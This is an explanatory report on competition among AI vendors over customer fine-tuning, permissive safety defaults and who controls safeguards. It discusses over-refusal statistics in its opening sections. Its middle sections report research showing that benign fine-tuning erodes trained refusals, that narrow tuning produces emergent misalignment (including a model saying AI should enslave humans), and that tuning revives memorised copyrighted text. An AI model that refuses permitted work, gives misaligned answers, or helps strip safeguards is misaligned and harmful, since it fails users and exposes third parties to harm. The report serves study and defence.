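# Competition among AI vendors over customer fine-tuning and permissive safety defaults

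## Fine-tuning, safeguards and defaults: the basic terms

AI vendors sell access to AI models or to the means of retraining them. Business customers often want to change how a model behaves, and some vendors let them train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, or just tuning. Tuning can also weaken the safeguards that the vendor built in to keep the model from giving harmful help. So each vendor has to decide how much freedom to give customers while competing with other vendors for their business.

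Suppose a bank is choosing between two vendors whose models are equally capable. One sells its model as is, with filters that the bank cannot change. The other lets the bank retrain the model on the bank's own records and turn the filters off.

The bank has legitimate reasons to prefer the permissive offer. Morgan Stanley fine-tuned an in-house tool on its own decades-old code to turn languages such as Cobol into plain English specifications for programmers. Its technology chief estimated that this saved 280,000 developer hours, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026). Looser filters are useful because a fraud team routinely asks about crime. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of content moderation in specialised fields, pairs a request for a way to launder money through chains of transfers and intermediary accounts with a request for the best ways to catch people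 doing it. A crude filter that blocked the whole topic would stop both.

If the bank signs with the permissive vendor, the strict vendor loses a contract because of its safeguards. Its managers may well loosen them before the next pitch, and the next customer may pose more risk than a bank. Does competition push vendors to loosen their safeguards, and if so, what would stop them?

Vendors have particular reason to court banks, which hold industry knowledge that AI developers need to build models for specialised work. Companies with this knowledge have strong bargaining power as customers, and they fear that sharing it would train a future competitor. A major American financial services firm is among those that have turned down requests for data, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026).

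### What fine-tuning changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them. When a customer only writes instructions for the model, the weights don't change, and the effect ends when the instructions are removed. Fine-tuning changes the weights or adds to them, so its effect persists. It adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on the new training examples, and doesn't automatically protect the weights that produce refusals.

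OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) defines fine-tuning as continuing to train a model on a smaller, specialised dataset to improve it at a specific task. The guide still describes the methods well, although in May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve tuning platform to organisations that had never used it.

In supervised tuning, the customer supplies pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and training brings the model's predictions closer to those outputs. The bank might pair old Cobol routines with descriptions that its senior engineers wrote. The method works well for format, tone and complex instructions, but OpenAI advises against using it to add entirely new knowledge.

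Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer marked as better. In OpenAI's worked example, an imaginary company called Good Vibes Corp wants an exuberant support assistant, so each of the 500 training and test pairs marks a gushing reply as better than a curt one. The usual technique, direct preference optimisation, has a setting called beta, which runs from 0 to 2 and controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour. The model barely changes when beta is near 2 and adapts aggressively when it is near 0. The example uses 0.1. The earlier behaviour includes refusals trained by the vendor, so a beta value chosen to adjust style may affect those refusals too.

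In reinforcement tuning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well, so the method needs no example answers. AWS's *Customization techniques* explains that the grader can be a program that checks the result or a second language model that judges it. For example, a bank could run the translated program and test whether it gives the same figures as the old one. Whoever writes the grader decides what counts as success, and a grader that rewards only finished work gives no credit for a justified refusal.

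Vendors train models to refuse requests with much the same methods used in customer fine-tuning. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists reinforcement learning from human ratings and supervised tuning on examples of refusal among the standard methods. A customer with tuning access can therefore use a version of the methods that produced the refusals.

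For a long time cost limited who could have that access. Retraining every weight leaves the vendor with a complete separate model for each customer, which is hopelessly expensive for a model with 175 billion weights. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, offered a way round this with low-rank adapters. Write one of the model's tables of weights as W, with h rows and d columns. The method freezes W and trains two thin tables, A (h by r) and B (r by d), where r is a small number. The tuned model then uses

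W′ = W + AB.

If h and d are both 4,096, W holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 8, A and B together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Engineers usually adapt only some of the tables, so the reduction across a whole model can be much larger. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, Hu and colleagues reported up to 10,000 times fewer trained numbers and a threefold cut in training memory.

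They originally suggested merging the adapter into the weights before use, which gives every customer a full copy again. But the vendor can also keep one base model running and add each customer's adapter as that customer's requests arrive. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters at once this way. Tinker, a tuning service from the start-up Thinking Machines, also uses adapters, and SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025) notes that teams can share a model's core parameters instead of each holding a copy. Adapters make tuning cheap enough to sell to small customers as well as banks, but they don't preserve the refusals. Although the base weights stay intact on the vendor's machines, the bank's questions go to W + AB, which can behave quite differently from W.

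### Where the safeguards sit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review with international backing, separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that operate while the model is in use. The first kind includes trained refusals, which may leave the model still knowing how to do what it refuses. It also includes deliberate gaps in knowledge, which developers create by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

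The other safeguards sit outside the model. Filters are usually separate classifiers, small models that check the customer's request and the answer. Monitoring looks for signs of misuse across many requests, because a user can split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent. Identity checks, which the UK AI Security Institute calls access safeguards, keep dangerous users from reaching the system. Contract terms forbid certain uses and give the vendor grounds to close an account.

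Customers, rather than vendors, control some external safeguards. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls that operate while models run, includes both classifiers on Anthropic's servers that can stop an answer and an OpenAI toolkit in which the customer writes the rules. A vendor can truthfully advertise either as "guardrails", but the customer decides what the toolkit blocks.

What happens to each layer depends on where the customer does the tuning. Open weights are weights that anyone may download, run and retrain.

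| Safeguard | Where it sits | Customer tunes on the vendor's servers | Customer downloads open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Tuning can weaken them | Tuning can weaken them, out of the vendor's sight |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Around the model | They keep working unless the vendor lets the customer switch them off | None, unless the customer installs some |
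| Monitoring | Around the model | The vendor can watch requests and inspect training data | The vendor sees nothing |
| Identity checks | Around the model | The vendor can refuse an account | Copies circulate beyond any check |
| Contract terms | Around the model | The vendor can cut off a customer who breaks them | A licence may apply, but the vendor cannot recall the weights |

Licensed weights fall between the two columns. The customer may retrain them under contract, but only where the vendor allows them to run. The contract also determines how much monitoring remains.

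No single layer is dependable, so developers stack several. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers given ten tries still got past safeguards about half the time. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, which makes the filters the obvious fallback, but the permissive vendor lets the bank switch those off too.

### Defaults, and three ways to loosen them

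A safety default is the safeguard setting that applies when a customer changes nothing. A default is permissive if it blocks less than it could or if customers can switch it off without review.

Defaults matter because people tend to leave them alone. American employers who automatically enrolled new staff in a retirement plan, but let them opt out, ended up with many more savers than employers who asked staff to sign up. If AI customers behave the same way, the vendor's default decides the safeguards for most of them, even when other settings are available. But a bank with a compliance department may review its settings more carefully than a new employee reviews an enrollment form, and the customers with the most to gain from looser settings are the most likely to look for them.

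The usual explanation for why honest customers seek more permissive models is over-refusal, where models turn down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89, across 32 leading systems, between a model's safety score and its rate of over-refusal. Explaining the reason for a request may not help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), which tested small models that an office can run on its own machines, found that invoking legal authority made them refuse more often, and it points to a similar result for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity.

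In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four freely available filters at the data company Bloomberg. They used 5,898 queries that fell under a list of finance-specific risks, such as market abuse and leaking confidential information. With their default instructions, the filters caught between 7% and 22% of these queries. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to cover the financial risks, the best filter caught 35%, but it also blocked 32.8% of 649 ordinary business queries. Even a far better filter can frustrate staff when misuse is rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries and one query in 10,000 is malicious, it blocks about a hundred legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops.

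These were general-purpose filters from 2025 or earlier, and the ones that vendors run on their own services may do better. Still, a bank that switches off a general filter may lose little protection against the offences its regulators punish, and it may replace the filter with a stricter, better-targeted one. A customer that asks for control is therefore not necessarily asking for less safety, but a vendor that grants control often cannot tell which customers want less safety.

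Microsoft divides up that control in its cloud service. In 2024, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* described a default that blocked medium- and high-severity content and allowed low-severity content. Microsoft lets every customer move the threshold, but customers need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

A vendor in Microsoft's position could loosen its safeguards in three ways. It could change the default, for example by blocking only high-severity content, which would affect every customer who never changes the settings. It could give customers more freedom to change the default by dropping the approval step. Or it could reduce its oversight of customers by reviewing applications less carefully or monitoring fewer accounts. The right to fine-tune belongs in the second category because it lets customers alter trained refusals even where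 no setting does.

Outsiders can observe some of this more easily than the rest. A new default or permission usually appears in the documentation, but a vendor can halve its monitoring team without changing the documentation at all. Anyone who judges vendors by their published settings will therefore miss some of the loosening, possibly the most important part.

### Outside harm and competing rule-makers

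Outside harm is harm to people who are neither the vendor nor the customer. Economists call it a negative externality, and the textbook case is a factory whose smoke settles on the neighbours. If a tuned model leads the bank into market abuse, the bank may pay fines, so it has reason to care. If another customer uses the same permissive settings to write fraudulent emails, the victims bear losses that neither the vendor's price nor the customer's budget includes. Governments can face a similar temptation under regulatory competition, in which governments or regulators compete for firms that can choose whose rules they operate under. A state that collects fees from such firms, while people elsewhere bear the damage, gains by relaxing its rules, and its rivals then have reason to do the same. In this race to the bottom, standards fall below the level that serves everyone affected. Competition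 can also raise standards towards that level, in a race to the top, for instance where investors pay more for companies under strict rules.

The history of competing jurisdictions is relevant to AI vendors because the incentives have the same structure. In both cases, whoever sets the terms earns money from customers who can leave, and the people at risk are not party to the agreement. That history also covers decades of outcomes, while the AI market is too young to have a comparable record.

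Vendors differ from governments in ways that weaken the comparison. A vendor answers to its owners, while a government answers to voters, who may include some of the people its lax rules hurt. But an injured stranger may be able to sue a vendor, and suing a state over a badly drafted company law is much harder. Vendors also compete on price and ability, so a bank might accept strict filters to get a cheaper or better model. Finally, two vendors in one country share a government that can impose a floor, meaning a minimum standard for all competitors, whereas no authority can impose one on sovereign states without their consent.

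## How customer tuning weakens a model's safeguards

A bank that tunes a model to explain old COBOL code can unintentionally make it more helpful to criminals. The bank may not notice, because the model does get better at explaining COBOL.

### Why harmless examples undo refusals

A model produces its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each request x in the customer's data, supervised tuning reduces

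loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the customer's answer and p is the probability that the model gives each one. The bank's examples all answer the request. Training therefore rewards answering thousands of times and never rewards a refusal.

Customer tuning would threaten safeguards less if the vendor's safety training had changed the model deeply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models with their raw versions, which had no safety training. In harmful answers, the chat and raw versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens but similar probabilities to the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests. The raw Llama-2 gave harmful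 answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that rate to 2.1%, nearly as large a reduction as the full safety training produced.

Safety training is fragile if it only makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer. The chance of a harmful answer is the chance that the model starts one multiplied by the chance that it continues. In a hypothetical example, safety training cuts the first chance to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9, so the model gives a harmful answer about once in 1,100 tries and looks very safe. If customer tuning then raises only the first chance, to 0.5, the rate of harmful answers rises to 45%.

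### What happened when researchers tried it

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the effect with ordinary data. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly, on public datasets that developers commonly use. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct adds questions about images. They trained each model on the data for one pass, then gave it 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

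| Model | Tuning data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals. Training with larger, less stable updates generally increased the damage, but extra passes through the data didn't necessarily do so.

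Newer models still show the effect, but it depends heavily on the tuning data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 tuned versions of eight open chat models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 to 32 billion weights each. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Most of the damage came from general instruction data. Adapter tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points, and tuning on a set of programming instructions did so in 15 of 21 runs. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B refused both before tuning and after tuning on the maths problems, but it began laying out a plan after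 tuning on Alpaca.

Adapters weakened safeguards less than retraining every weight did. On the three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 0.7% of harmful requests to answering between 34% and 59% with adapters, and between 53% and 84% after full retraining. Larger models may hold up slightly better, since the largest Qwen3 model answered 13% to 22% after tuning on the same data and the smallest answered 23% to 34%. This is weak evidence about the leading vendors' models, which are far bigger than any in the test.

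The biggest change since 2023 is in how researchers explain the effect. Qi and colleagues had suggested that tuning might make a model forget its safety training. To test this, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 tuned models, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the reply begins. There, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in models whose refusals held.

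So after tuning, the model still has the information that a request is harmful, but the step from that information to a refusal weakens. A probe can only show that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Still, a weakening at that step fits the earlier finding about opening words, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also argues that harmless tuning disrupts a route on the output side of the model. It cites cases where 100 examples were enough to do this.

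The lack of refusals in the customer's data can't be the whole cause, though, because maths problems contain no refusals either. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the human-written answers with answers from the model itself, a small Llama. Tuning the model on its own answers did far less damage. The damage seems to depend on how far the examples pull a model away from the way it already answers.

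### How far to trust the numbers

The results don't all agree. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B after tuning on the same collection of maths problems that left its refusals intact in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Training recipes and tests differ between studies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on those problems. After tuning, the model was safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

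They also found that an automated judge made mistakes. Models that they had tuned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes replied to harmful requests the same way, and the judge marked many of those replies unsafe. Results also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues repeated identical tuning runs with different random seeds, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled could, in the worst case, be 73% or 82%. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found no consistent effect on safety across several adapter-style methods, as it could fall, hold or improve.

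Specialised models, which most paying customers want, show the same spread. In *SafeTune* (2026), tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors cut its refusals of harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on a medical exam barely changed. In *SafeCOMM* (2025), tuning on telecoms data raised Llama-2's harmfulness on one test from 5.0% to 36.7%. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The original model had an unsafe-response score of 1.6, one medical version scored 4.8, and the other, UltraMedical, scored 61.2. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which used different requests, lists UltraMedical as the medical tuning that consistently improved safety.

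Customer tuning does weaken a model's safeguards, but nobody can predict the effect well from the subject of the tuning data. A customer or vendor who wants to know how tuning affected a particular model has to test that model, preferably more than once and with more than one set of questions.

Fraser and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service and, encouragingly, it became less harmful. OpenAI's log of the job listed a safety evaluation. Partway through the tests, OpenAI also flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because some of the test requests asked for it. In 2023, tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same two datasets through the same service had made it much more harmful. OpenAI's checks are the most likely reason for the difference, because the open models in Fraser's study all became more harmful. The comparison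 doesn't prove this, since the model had also changed and outsiders can't see what OpenAI does during tuning.

### Damage that a refusal test would miss

Some tuned models still refuse harmful requests but misbehave on innocent ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026; results first reported in February 2025) describes what happened when GPT-4o was tuned on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It was also asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, some of them saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate of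 misaligned answers was about 50%.

The controls make the result hard to dismiss. Models trained on secure code showed no such behaviour, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This suggests the model picks up something about intent as well as content. Stopping training early doesn't seem to solve the problem, because the model learns the task and the misbehaviour together. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found none that taught the narrow task just as well while clearly preserving the model's broader behaviour.

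Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for patterns of internal activity that tuning had strengthened. They found several that correspond to nasty characters, and one "toxic persona" pattern that controlled the misalignment most strongly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced such patterns to web text about villains and domination. Strengthening single patterns made healthy models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening them returned misaligned models nearly to normal.

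Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how far each test question lay from the tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The tuned model gave worse answers to questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Recasting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the misbehaviour by about half. They also took the internal "misalignment direction" from a model tuned on insecure code and removed it from a model tuned on bad medical advice, which made the second model behave worse. Both sides may be partly right, since an internal pattern can drive the behaviour in one model without being common to all models. The distance result is more useful to a vendor, who can measure distance before training to choose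 which questions to test afterwards.

The bank's old code surely has some security holes, but this probably shouldn't worry it much. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, at least 75% of the code had to be insecure before the broad misbehaviour appeared. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

Tuning can also undo protections against copying. Vendors train models not to recite copyrighted books, and have told courts that such measures work. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a writing-software company might, and tested them on 81 copyrighted books. Before tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average and never more than 26 words in a row. After tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books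 that weren't in the tuning data, with single runs of more than 460 words. Tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels made the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect on the one book used for that test. Tuning on machine-written stories had almost no effect, which suggests that tuning was probably reviving text the models had already memorised.

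The headline percentage needs careful reading because it counts any run of at least five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. When the tuning data came from a different author, three quarters of the matched text lay in runs of five to nine words. But for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of the book. Google's output filters lowered some of Gemini's scores, as one would expect of a safeguard outside the model's weights. The copying harms authors, who are neither the vendor nor the customer.

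### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to mix refusals into the customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before tuning. Adding 1,000 examples did not lower the rate further. They did not measure the effect on the customer's task.

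Another approach limits how far tuning can move the model. Since the opening words carry so much of the safety training, Qi and colleagues (2024) held those in place and left the rest fairly free. Their method multiplies the training push on each token by

w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old is the probability that the original model gave the token and p_new is the current one. At the start the two are equal and w is 1, which is ordinary tuning. As the token becomes more likely than it was, w shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. They set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 from the sixth onwards. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the push falls to about 2% of normal in the opening and stays at about 89% later on.

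SafeLoRA, an older method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, works on the weights. It subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's to find the directions in which the vendor's later training moved them. If a customer's adapter points too far from those directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with the part that lies along them. The method is imprecise because the vendor's later training also taught the model to follow instructions, so the directions don't reflect safety alone.

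A vendor can also repair a model after tuning. *SafeTune* includes methods that adjust the tuned weights to restore lost refusals, and they run in seconds. On the medical model, a method called task arithmetic recovered about half of the lost refusals with almost no loss of accuracy. When the same method was applied at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

| Defence | Model and task | Harmful answers, without → with | Task score, without → with | Source |
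|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the opening words | Llama-2-7B, summarising chats | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Hold the opening words | Llama-2-7B, maths | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| SafeLoRA, set for accuracy | Llama-8B, maths | 6.9% → 3.2% | 68.5 → 67.8 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| SafeLoRA, set for safety | Llama-8B, maths | 6.9% → 2.5% | 68.5 → 49.7 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
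| Repair after tuning | Llama-3B, medical | 42.5% → 28.0% (not refused) | 50.6 → 50.0 | *SafeTune* |

SafeLoRA's mild setting halves the harmful answers and lowers accuracy by less than a point, while its strict setting removes a little more harm but lowers accuracy by almost 19 points. No setting is safe to copy from one model to another. On a set of science questions, SafeLoRA set for accuracy made a Qwen model with 8 billion weights both less accurate and more harmful.

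Screening the customer's data doesn't reduce task performance, provided that it doesn't throw out useful examples, but it requires the vendor to read data that a bank may consider confidential. It also can't do much about accidental erosion of safeguards, because the examples responsible are harmless in themselves. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that such examples can pass toxicity filters. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training a model only on number sequences written by a misaligned model could make it misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that screening by vendors cannot reliably stop customers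 who deliberately remove safeguards.

Testing the finished model catches what screening misses, and because it leaves the weights alone, it doesn't directly reduce performance either. A model like the one tuned on insecure code would pass a test made only of harmful requests. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a broader test, in which an AI agent examines the training data, the original model and the tuned one, then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent has to check whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful replies are specific enough to be useful, and whether it responds harmfully to innocent requests. Filters need testing too if customers tune them. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), tuning guard models, which serve as filters, on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. A bank that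 replaces the vendor's general filter with one it has tuned itself could have the same problem.

Vendors can also try to make the original model harder to damage. Qi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmful and then turns into a refusal, so that safety no longer depended on the first few words. The model kept more of its safeguards after tuning on harmless data but remained vulnerable to tuning on harmful data. Its win rate against a reference model in a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a method that trains in stages. It suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard preference training did, and the gain lasted deep into the reply.

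A more drastic option is to delete some of the model's weights before release. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), this cut harmfulness after tuning on Dolly by 88% in an 8-billion-weight Llama, but by only 32% in a 32-billion-weight Qwen. The choice of safety data may also matter. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals lasted longer when the vendor's safety examples were less similar to the customer's data, but this is hard to apply for a vendor with thousands of customers.

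### Lax by not checking

The bank will judge its tuned model by how well it explains Cobol. It has no reason to ask the model for help with money laundering, so it won't find out that the refusals have weakened. The medical model shows that the task score may not reveal this either. Two vendors could sell the bank the same tuning service with the same default settings, and one could be much laxer because it never tests the tuned model.

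A vendor that doesn't test its tuned models saves money. The tests needn't be expensive, as most of those described here used a few hundred to a couple of thousand questions. The greater burden comes when a model fails, because the careful vendor then has to repair it, deliver a slightly less accurate one, or withhold a model the customer has paid for. The vendor that didn't test delivers on time, with documentation that looks just as strict.

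The competitive pressure on the careful vendor depends on which defence it uses. It would probably keep the bank's business if the defence lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, but would probably lose it if accuracy fell by 19 points. Weaker refusals may hurt nobody if only the bank's programmers use the model, but they may matter a great deal if the bank later uses the same model in a public chatbot. A vendor that ran no tests would have no evidence with which to warn the bank.

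## Who sells tunable models and which safeguards the vendor keeps

A vendor can test a tuned model and filter its answers only while it has access to the model, and some deals on sale in December 2026 give it no access. The bank has four main ways to get a tuned model. It can tune a closed model through a vendor's service, uploading examples without holding the weights. It can license weights and retrain them, but run them only in the vendor's cloud. It can pay a company to tune an open model on that company's machines. Or it can download open weights and tune them itself.

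| Channel | Products | Who screens the training data | Who runs the filters | Who sees the use | Who can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, vendor's service | Google's Gemini tuning, Microsoft Frontier Tuning, Amazon Nova Forge, Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock | The company running the service | The company running the service | The company running the service | The company running the service |
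| Licensed weights | MAI Licensed Weights | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Microsoft, which runs the cloud |
| Hosted tuning of open weights | Inkling on Tinker, Mistral Forge on Mistral's machines | The host, if it chooses to | The host or the customer, if either installs any | The host, while the model stays on its machines | The host, but the customer can go elsewhere |
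| Weights on the customer's machines | Downloaded Inkling, Gemma or Qwen, Mistral Forge on site | Only the customer | Only the customer | Only the customer | Nobody, in practice |

The company that runs a tuning service is not always the one that made the model, and it can keep selling tuning after the maker stops. Anthropic offers tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and only through Amazon's Bedrock service. Microsoft offers tuning of OpenAI's models on its cloud platform, Foundry. It told customers that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and it extended the service for existing users.

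Amazon's Nova Forge, launched in December 2025, lets customers intervene earlier in training. They can start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained Nova model, and mix their own data with Amazon's. The finished model runs in Amazon's cloud, so Amazon can still filter it or close the account. But a checkpoint saved before refusal training hasn't been trained to refuse requests, so the model's safety depends on what Amazon and the customer add afterwards.

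Microsoft began offering licensed weights in November 2026. *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that companies can license the weights of Microsoft's MAI models but may run them only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) describes a customised model that runs in the customer's own Azure account, while the weights stay unpublished. The offer is initially limited to companies that work directly with Microsoft's staff, which gives Microsoft a chance to turn away a customer it distrusts.

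Microsoft would probably have the Azure clause even if nobody there worried about misuse. The Decoder argues that Microsoft offers many models because it makes its money from Azure and from customers who find it hard to leave. Rivals are unlikely to make Microsoft drop a clause that earns it money, so its power to cut a customer off looks fairly secure. It is unclear whether Microsoft would use that power against a large customer.

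A host has much less control over a model with open weights. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company doesn't present Inkling as the strongest model available and is betting that businesses want a model they can customize. Customers can tune it on the company's Tinker service or download the full weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the company closes a customer's Tinker account, the customer can continue on its own machines.

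Mistral, a French vendor, sells Forge, which can run on Mistral's machines or entirely inside the customer's data centre. For on-site use, Mistral charges a licence fee and, if the customer wants, sends its own scientists to help. "We don't see anything of it," Elisa Salamanca, its head of product, told VentureBeat about the data that customers use on site. She presented this as an advantage over rivals that require customers to upload their data. But Mistral also can't screen the data, and the customer's staff would have to do any testing or invite Mistral's scientists to do it.

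Even large vendors build on downloaded weights. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that Microsoft built Decision-1.1, a model that makes routine choices inside software, on Google's Gemma 4. Google has no technical way to supervise how Microsoft's customers use the model.

### What customers may not tune away

Thinking Machines Lab relies partly on a contract, its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which applies to Inkling's weights and any modified version, whether or not they are used on Tinker. The policy bans use for weapons, malicious code, fraud, unlicensed financial advice and automated decisions that affect a person's financial rights, so the bank couldn't let a tuned Inkling reject loan applications by itself.

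The policy is less strict about tuning. Customers may not "circumvent, disable, or remove measures" built into the model in order to do something the policy bans. On the most natural reading, whether a customer breaks this rule depends on their purpose. A fraudster who removes the model's refusals to write phishing emails breaks it, but a bank that unintentionally weakens those refusals by tuning on Cobol examples does not. Customers must also tell their users about any known material risks, but a bank that never tests its model has none to report.

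The terms apply "unless we have otherwise agreed in writing". This is ordinary legal wording, but it means a big customer could negotiate looser terms without outsiders finding out.

Technical checks can catch accidents that a rule about purpose would miss. Microsoft scans the training data for tuning jobs on its cloud. If it finds harmful content, such as hate or violence, above a set severity, it stops the job and doesn't charge the customer. If the data passes, Microsoft then tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can use it. This test matters more than the scan in the bank's case, because the bank's Cobol examples would probably pass the scan.

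Honest customers complain when these checks go wrong. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer insists that a rejected file was clean and fully compliant. Another complains of spending time and money on a dataset that was blocked a month later. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training a model to plan data analysis repeated a job that had previously passed, with the same data and settings, and the new model failed OpenAI's safety tests. A reply said that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this.

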